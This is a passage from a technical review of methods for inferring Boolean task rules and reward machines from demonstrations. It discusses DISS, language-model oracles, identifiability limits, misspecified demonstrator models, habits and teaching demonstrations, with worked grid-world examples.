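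The description was not sufficient by itself either. Even when it contained all three rules, the search needed 5 to 15 iterations to find a good automaton, and so it needed labels from the demonstrations. Leaving out the drying rule made little difference to the preferred version. In the first version of *L∗LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) suggest that the labels DISS derives from the demonstrations make up for the missing rule.

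The original L∗ algorithm did no better than the preferred version and often did worse, especially when the description was incomplete or the language model could not answer "unsure". L∗ asks about sequences to work out individual transitions, and many of those questions don't matter for choosing among small automata, but a wrong answer to any of them can still add unnecessary states. L∗ also has no way to handle "unsure", so the program had to treat it as "no".

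Two other ways of using a language model failed. Asking one to write out the whole automaton produced seemingly random structures, according to the 2024 version. Asking for a program that classifies sequences never led to an adequate automaton. The models' reasoning suggested that this was because they decided the question at hand hastily and spent most of their effort describing the program.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also measured how often language models answered wrongly without demonstrations. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo 30 questions about each of the seven Tomita grammars, which are simple rules about sequences of zeros and ones. The error rate ranged from 3 to 100 per cent, with a median of 33 per cent. They report that letting the models answer "unsure" reduced the error rate by up to 10 per cent. However, their tables list the same number of wrong answers with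 and without this option, so it seems that "unsure" did not replace any wrong answers.

Current language models are far more capable than those of 2023 and 2024, so these error rates don't show how often current models would make mistakes. A better model would need less correction on rules that the description states. It could still only guess at a rule that the user left out, so demonstrations would remain useful for identifying such rules.

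### Learning from a policy instead of a few demonstrations

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) also uses a maximum-entropy demonstrator but doesn't score candidates by likelihood. It aims to recover a reward machine, a finite automaton that outputs numerical rewards as it reads a sequence of events. It assumes that the demonstrator follows the policy that maximizes a combination of reward and entropy, and that the observer knows the probability of each action in each state after every sequence of events up to a certain length.

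If the demonstrator's action probabilities in the same state differ after two histories, the machine must be in a different internal state after each. For example, a robot next to a charger will usually move onto it when dry and turn away when wet, so the machine must be in different internal states after the histories "blue" and "blue, brown". Each such pair of histories becomes a constraint, and a satisfiability solver searches for the smallest machine that meets all of them. Shehab and colleagues prove that, if the known histories are long enough, the resulting machine produces the same behaviour in that environment as the true one.

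This guarantee is stronger than any available for DISS, but it requires much more information. The 2025 paper leaves open how well the method works when the observer has to estimate the policy from a limited number of demonstrations. With only two demonstrations, the observed frequencies would differ by chance at almost every point, and treating each difference as real would make the machine store irrelevant information. DISS can work with one or two demonstrations because its constraints are only guesses, which it can withdraw if the energy rises.

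*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) also removes the assumption that the observer knows which features of the environment matter. On the grid, this would mean learning which tiles count as water or chargers as well as the rule. The observer needs histories of up to |S| · u² steps to be sure of the result, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper limit on the number of states in the machine. For 64 tiles and a five-state machine, that comes to 1,600 steps. There are far too many histories of that length to examine, so the observer starts with short ones and asks for extensions where needed.

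A person can also answer the questions. In *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback*, Shah (2026) learns automata by asking whether a sequence is acceptable and which of two sequences the person prefers. On the Tomita grammars, adding preference questions changed the number of other questions only a little for simple automata and more for complicated ones. If a person finds it easier to compare two sequences than to judge one, this could be a practical way to get the labels that DISS has to guess.

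## What demonstrations cannot settle and how the demonstrator model can be wrong

A person who answers questions about a rule can supply information that demonstrations lack. Demonstrations may not distinguish one rule from another, and more of them from the same environment will not help. If the observer's model of the demonstrator is wrong, more demonstrations can make the observer more confident in a wrong rule.

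### Rules that produce the same behaviour

On a map without lava, "recharge" and "recharge and avoid lava" are satisfied by the same traces. They therefore have the same q, the same causal policy and the same likelihood, so demonstrations on that map never shift the odds between them. If each extra symbol halves the prior, the four symbols of the lava clause make "recharge" 16 times as probable as the full rule, however many demonstrations are given. A robot that prefers the shorter rule is then free to enter lava on other maps, although nobody has shown that lava is safe.

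In a less obvious case from Vazquez-Chanlatte, the rules "reach a yellow tile" and "reach a yellow tile at least twice" predict identical behaviour if a one-way door prevents a robot from reaching one yellow tile without crossing a second. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same limit for reward machines. Machines that encode the same reward in an environment give the same rewards for every event sequence the environment permits, but may give different rewards for other sequences. This is why the guarantee of Shehab and colleagues covers behaviour only in the given environment.

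Rules that differ slightly are nearly as hard to distinguish. Suppose a calm map has one lava tile in a far corner, so that an agent acting at random recharges with probability 0.01 and recharges without touching lava with probability 0.0099. Each successful demonstration then favours the full rule by a factor of 1.01, so it would take about 276 of them to overcome the prior odds of 16 to 1.

A second map can do this much faster. If lava lies across the direct route, random action might recharge with probability 0.01, but recharge without touching lava with probability only 0.002. Each successful demonstration then favours the full rule by a factor of 5, so two are enough. A side remark can also help. If people say "mind the red tiles" nine times as often when the rule forbids lava as when it doesn't, hearing it multiplies the odds that the rule forbids lava by nine. This has the same effect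 as about 219 demonstrations on the map with the remote tile, and it works even on the map with no lava.

None of this matters to a robot that stays on the original map. Skalse and Abate (2024) make the same distinction for rewards in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An observer needs the demonstrator's actual preferences to understand the demonstrator, but not just to copy the behaviour.

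### Features that the observer does not record

No candidate can express a rule about something the observer does not record. Suppose the demonstrator must keep off a carpet, but the observer sees only the tile colours. The carpet covers the direct route to the charger, and the way round it crosses a brown tile. "Visit brown before yellow" then fits every demonstration and has a low q, so the observer adopts it with growing confidence. On another map, the robot would make a pointless trip to a brown tile and might then drive over the carpet.

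The method of Shehab and colleagues that learns its own state labels might single out the tiles under the carpet. But nothing in its data would show what those tiles have in common, so what it learned would not apply to a new map.

Economists meet the same problem when they infer preferences from choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists usually assume the decision maker sees things the analyst doesn't. A perfectly consistent person then appears to choose at random, and under one common assumption about the unseen influences, the choice probabilities have the same exponential form as in the maximum-entropy models. Treating unseen influences as randomness works if they vary independently from one choice to the next, but the effect of a fixed influence, such as a carpet that stays in place, looks like a rule.

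### A demonstrator who misjudges the odds

Even with the right vocabulary, the inference depends on a model of the demonstrator. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume that the environment is known and that the demonstrations are independent and come from a single policy with one level of competence. The causal policy also uses the environment's true probabilities, as if the demonstrator knew them.

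A demonstrator may overestimate the risk of slipping into lava. Suppose a robot can reach the charger by a long, safe route or by a short one on which it slips into lava with probability 1/32. The demonstrator, whose rationality λ is 10, believes that the probability is 1/4 and therefore takes the long route 92 per cent of the time. The candidate specifications are the true rule, "recharge and avoid lava", and a stricter one that also forbids the tiles beside the lava.

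| | Observer assumes slip probability 1/32 | Observer assumes 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the long route under the true rule | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the long route under the stricter rule | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Factor favouring the stricter rule after ten long routes | 240 | 2.2 |

An observer who uses the true odds mistakes the person's fear for a prohibition. A single short route among the ten demonstrations would reverse that conclusion, but this demonstrator takes the long route all ten times with probability 0.45. The observer could also mistake the fear for great competence, since a demonstrator with λ = 80 who knew the true odds would choose between these routes with exactly the same probabilities.

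Overconfidence has the opposite effect, because a demonstrator who thinks they never slip will take the short route freely. At λ = 100, each short route is about 12 times as likely under "recharge" alone as under the true rule, so the observer infers a rule without the lava clause.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases like these. To model pessimism and optimism, they multiplied each outcome's probability by e^(ωV), where V is the outcome's value, and rescaled the results to add up to one. A negative ω gives a pessimist. In the lava example, an ω of about −0.23 raises the probability of 1/32 to 1/4. With V in nats, ω = 1 distorts chance events the same way the trace-level model does, so that model in effect assumes an optimist.

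In 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible rewards, treating a biased person as merely noisy could give worse results than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength often worked much better. A correctly modelled bias could even reveal more than rational behaviour. In a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, drivers who planned three steps ahead revealed 0.70 nats about their reward, compared with 0.004 for those who planned seven steps ahead. Likewise, in the lava example, each long route favours the true rule over "recharge" by a factor of 1.85 if the observer knows about the demonstrator's fear, compared with 1.15 for a calm demonstrator.

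### How much a small error can matter

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the most pessimistic formal results. It measures the distance between the inferred and true rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. If the observer has the transition probabilities or the discount rate wrong by any amount, this distance cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. For small changes in the observed behaviour, it cannot be guaranteed to stay below 1. These results cover the maximum-causal-entropy model.

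A small error in the observer's probabilities can have a large effect. For example, a button might light one of two lamps with equal probability, with a reward of +1,000 for one lamp and −1,000 for the other. The expected reward is zero, so this part of the reward has no effect on behaviour. But if the observer thinks the +1,000 lamp has a 51 per cent chance, the same reward makes the button worth 20. The demonstrations do not limit the size of such offsetting rewards.

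A Boolean rule does not allow for them, because it values every success equally. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid their negative results, as long as the true reward remains among them. If a finite candidate set contains the true rule and the candidates predict different behaviour, a small enough error in the demonstrator model cannot change which rule eventually ranks first. But the tolerable error may be very small. On the map with the remote lava tile, the full rule gains only 0.01 nats per demonstration. Any modelling error that reduces this gain by more than 0.01 nats reverses the ranking, and more data then makes the wrong answer look more certain.

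### Misjudged and uneven competence

One reassuring result from Skalse and Abate is that inverse reinforcement learning tolerates any error in the assumed rationality. This is because, as Villin and colleagues explain, a learner that assumes half the true rationality infers a reward twice as large.

This protection carries over to Boolean rules only if the observer fits λ or p to each candidate rule, because a rule has no scale that could compensate for a wrong value. Suppose that random action satisfies the correct rule half the time, the demonstrator satisfies it 60 per cent of the time, and the observer assumes 99 per cent. The correct rule's log-likelihood is then lower than that of "true", the rule that permits everything, by an average of 1.15 nats per demonstration.

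Suppose instead that the demonstrator succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the observer assumes 60 per cent. The true rule gains 0.18 nats per demonstration, but a stricter rule that admits only 70 per cent of the successful traces gains 0.22, even though the demonstrator breaks it about three times in ten. In both cases, the observer settles on a rule that the demonstrator satisfies roughly as often as the observer expected, so overestimating competence leads to rules that are too permissive and underestimating it leads to rules that are too strict.

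Pooling people of different ability causes a similar problem. Suppose an expert satisfies a rule with q = 0.1 in five attempts out of five, and a novice in two out of five. All ten attempts satisfy a looser rule with q = 0.5. If the observer assumes a competence of 0.99 for everyone, the stricter rule scores 2.5 nats and the looser one 6.8. If the observer estimates each person's competence separately, the stricter rule scores 13.1 and the looser one 6.9, so the stricter rule ranks first.

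Competence can also vary within an episode. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) replaces the constant rationality with a function of the state. For example, someone may steer carefully near lava and carelessly on open floor. An observer who assumes a single value will tend to infer a prohibition that doesn't exist where the person is careful, and miss a real requirement where the person is careless.

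### Habits

The maximum-entropy models treat a demonstrator's departures from the best course as independent noise in each demonstration. Suppose two equally good routes pass an obstacle, one on each side. A person with no preference happens to go right the first time and then keeps doing so out of habit. Under the model, ten such demonstrations favour "recharge and pass on the right" over "recharge" by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But someone who picks a side at random and sticks to it goes right all ten times with probability 1/2, so the factor should be only 2. If the person takes their usual side nine times in ten, it should be 5.7. Ten people who each went right once would be much stronger evidence than one person who went right ten times.

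Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, propose a model that can learn such habits. It assigns probabilities to the whole policies a person might be following, rather than to separate actions or traces, and gives higher probability to policies with higher expected reward. Each observed action then updates these probabilities. If a commuter takes a slightly longer route for four days, this model predicts the same route on the fifth, whereas the usual noisy-rational model still predicts the shortest one.

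Laidlaw and Dragan tested the noisy-rational model and the policy model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. On all three kitchen layouts, the noisy-rational model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy model predicted them almost as well as a model trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchens, and it adapted to a new player in less than three minutes of play. But its predictions are much harder to compute because they require a distribution over all policies, which the researchers approximated with neural networks.

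Noisy-rational models do better on road routes, such as those of the Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Rawat and Rust describe a 360-million-parameter version for Google Maps, fitted to 110 million trips, that improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. One plausible reason for the difference is that the varied habits of millions of drivers partly cancel out, unlike those of a single player.

Milli and Dragan (2019) found in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that a model that predicts people better can still lead to worse inferences about their goals. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore overstate the connection when they argue that a model which cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known cannot recover the right reward from behaviour either. The Overcooked result is a strong reason to doubt the noisy-rational model, but nobody in that study tried to infer a rule.

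### Other aims and how to model them

People also want things that the rule doesn't mention, such as finishing quickly. A preference for short paths can lead the observer to add a deadline to the inferred rule, as in the six-step example. It can also hide a real prohibition, because someone in a hurry cuts close to the lava and seems not to mind the risk.

Vazquez-Chanlatte repairs the model by putting such preferences into the environment and leaving the rule Boolean. A constant chance that the episode ends at each step makes the modelled demonstrator hurry from the start. A battery can make this early haste milder. If the battery loses a unit with probability 0.31 at each step, one unit lasts 3.2 steps on average. Three units last 9.7 steps on average and cannot run out before the third step, so the demonstrator can be less hasty at first. The observer then has to know the charge or estimate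 it.

Vazquez-Chanlatte models caution by adding a chance of slipping. The modelled demonstrator then keeps its distance from obstacles where it can, but still uses a narrow corridor if there is no other way. Enlarging every obstacle can close that corridor and make the task impossible. With a slip probability of 1/4 in the model, the false prohibition loses almost all of its advantage, as the last column of the lava table shows.

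Noisy observations can explain brief violations. Suppose a robot clips the corner of a lava tile with five moves left, then takes the only five moves that still reach the charger. Because the rule is already broken, the ordinary model treats those moves as random and gives the sequence a probability of 1/1,024. If the robot had a 20 per cent chance of not noticing the lava, it may still have been trying to succeed, and at λ = 10 the same moves become nearly 200 times as likely. Vazquez-Chanlatte models a region as easier to notice near its centre, which also explains why people aim for the middle of a goal. Storing the last observation in the state avoids the much harder mathematics of hidden states.

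*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two general ways to improve a demonstrator model: adding detail by hand and learning the model from data. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) combines the two by assuming that mistakes come from limited planning and inferring how much planning each agent does.

More flexible demonstrator models can make it harder to separate the rule from the person's own tendencies. If someone always avoids brown tiles, the rule may forbid them, or the person may be afraid of them. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that learning the reward and the demonstrator model together from the same behaviour, with a preference for simplicity, always allows degenerate solutions. An observer can reduce the ambiguity by first watching the person do a task with a known rule, then keeping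 the slip or noise settings from that task when inferring a new rule.

### What the worst-case guarantee covers

Vazquez-Chanlatte defends the model by arguing that it doesn't have to describe how people think. He relies on the guarantee from Ziebart and colleagues that the maximum-causal-entropy policy minimises a forecaster's worst-case log-loss, and writes that this will "(hopefully) paper over modeling discrepancies".

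The guarantee still holds when the demonstrator has habits. Suppose a person in the two-button world tries to satisfy "starts with g" and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The model gives each of the four successful sequences probability 0.225 and each of the others 0.025. Its average loss is 1.71 nats, whether the person varies the successful sequences or always presses ggg when succeeding. Random guessing would give a loss of 2.08 nats.

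But the guarantee applies to each rule separately and does not identify the right one. Suppose the person always presses ggg when succeeding and starts with r otherwise. Then the rule "starts with gg" also has a success rate of 90 per cent. Its average loss is only 1.13 nats, so the observer will prefer it to the true rule. The forecasts for this person are good, but a robot that adopted the stricter rule would wrongly reject grr. The guarantee also does not hold if the person's assumed success rate or the assumed transition probabilities are wrong.

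### Demonstrations chosen to teach

People who know someone is learning from them may choose what to show. Chapter 6 of Vazquez-Chanlatte's thesis models a teacher who prefers sets of demonstrations that would make the learner more confident in the right rule.

Suppose the rule is "starts with g", its rivals are "starts with gg", "always g" and "g at least once", and p is 0.9. With equal priors, the learner is only 18 per cent confident in the right rule after seeing ggg and ggr, but 75 per cent confident after seeing grg and grr instead. If the learner is also considering "starts with gr", grg and grr give only 19 per cent. The teacher should then show one sequence that starts with gg and one that starts with gr, such as ggr and grr, which give 61 per cent. A teacher therefore has to anticipate the learner's mistakes. Vazquez-Chanlatte's program does this by repeatedly choosing demonstrations,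 using DISS to find other rules that explain them, and adding those rules to the rivals for the next round.

He tested the program with 250 participants recruited online through Prolific. They watched animations of a robot on a windy grid and tried to work out its rules. They knew there could be any number of rules, of three kinds: go to a colour, avoid a colour, or go to one colour after touching another. For each of five tasks, one group saw two demonstrations chosen to teach, and the other saw two ordinary ones sampled from the causal policy. Participants then described the rules and labelled five colour sequences as good or bad. Their score was the fraction they labelled correctly.

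On the two tasks without conditional rules, the choice of demonstrations made no significant difference. On two tasks with a conditional rule, such as drying off after touching water, the teaching demonstrations raised the scores. Results varied more on the fifth task, which had two triggers for the same detour, and Vazquez-Chanlatte thinks two demonstrations were too few to make both clear. He reports the averages only in a chart whose scale stops below 0.8, so even the better group mislabelled more than a fifth of the sequences on average, compared with half for guessing.

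The study shows that demonstrations chosen with the maximum-entropy model can help people learn conditional rules, but it doesn't test whether the model can infer rules from people's demonstrations. It used only one pair of teaching demonstrations per task, so some of the benefit may come from those pairs being particularly good.

Teaching breaks the assumption that demonstrations are independent, because the teacher chooses the second with the first in mind. The program selected episodes in which the wind pushed the robot onto a coloured tile and the robot then had to make the required detour. An observer who treats such demonstrations as ordinary draws can still rank the rules well, because the teacher chose them for that kind of observer and because the frequency of slips does not affect how the causal likelihood compares rules. But the success rate no longer measures competence if the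 teacher shows only successes, and an estimate of the wind based on these episodes would be too high.

An observer who knows that the demonstrator is teaching can infer more. In an example from Milli and Dragan, a person who is allowed to walk on both grass and pavement uses either, but one who wants to teach that grass is allowed always walks on the grass. A learner who expects teaching will therefore treat walking on the pavement as strong evidence that grass is forbidden, and will be badly misled if the person wasn't trying to teach.

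Milli and Dragan prove that reading an ordinary demonstrator as a teacher never gives better results than reading a teacher as an ordinary demonstrator. The proof assumes that each learner responds optimally to the kind of person it expects, and that teaching does not worsen results for a learner that expects ordinary behaviour. They also checked the result on data from 60 people who moved through grids with safe and dangerous colours, either to earn points for themselves or to teach someone else. Inferences were least accurate when the learner expected teaching from people who were not teaching. Even when people were trying to teach, the learner that expected ordinary behaviour did slightly better than the one that expected teaching, though the difference was not significant.
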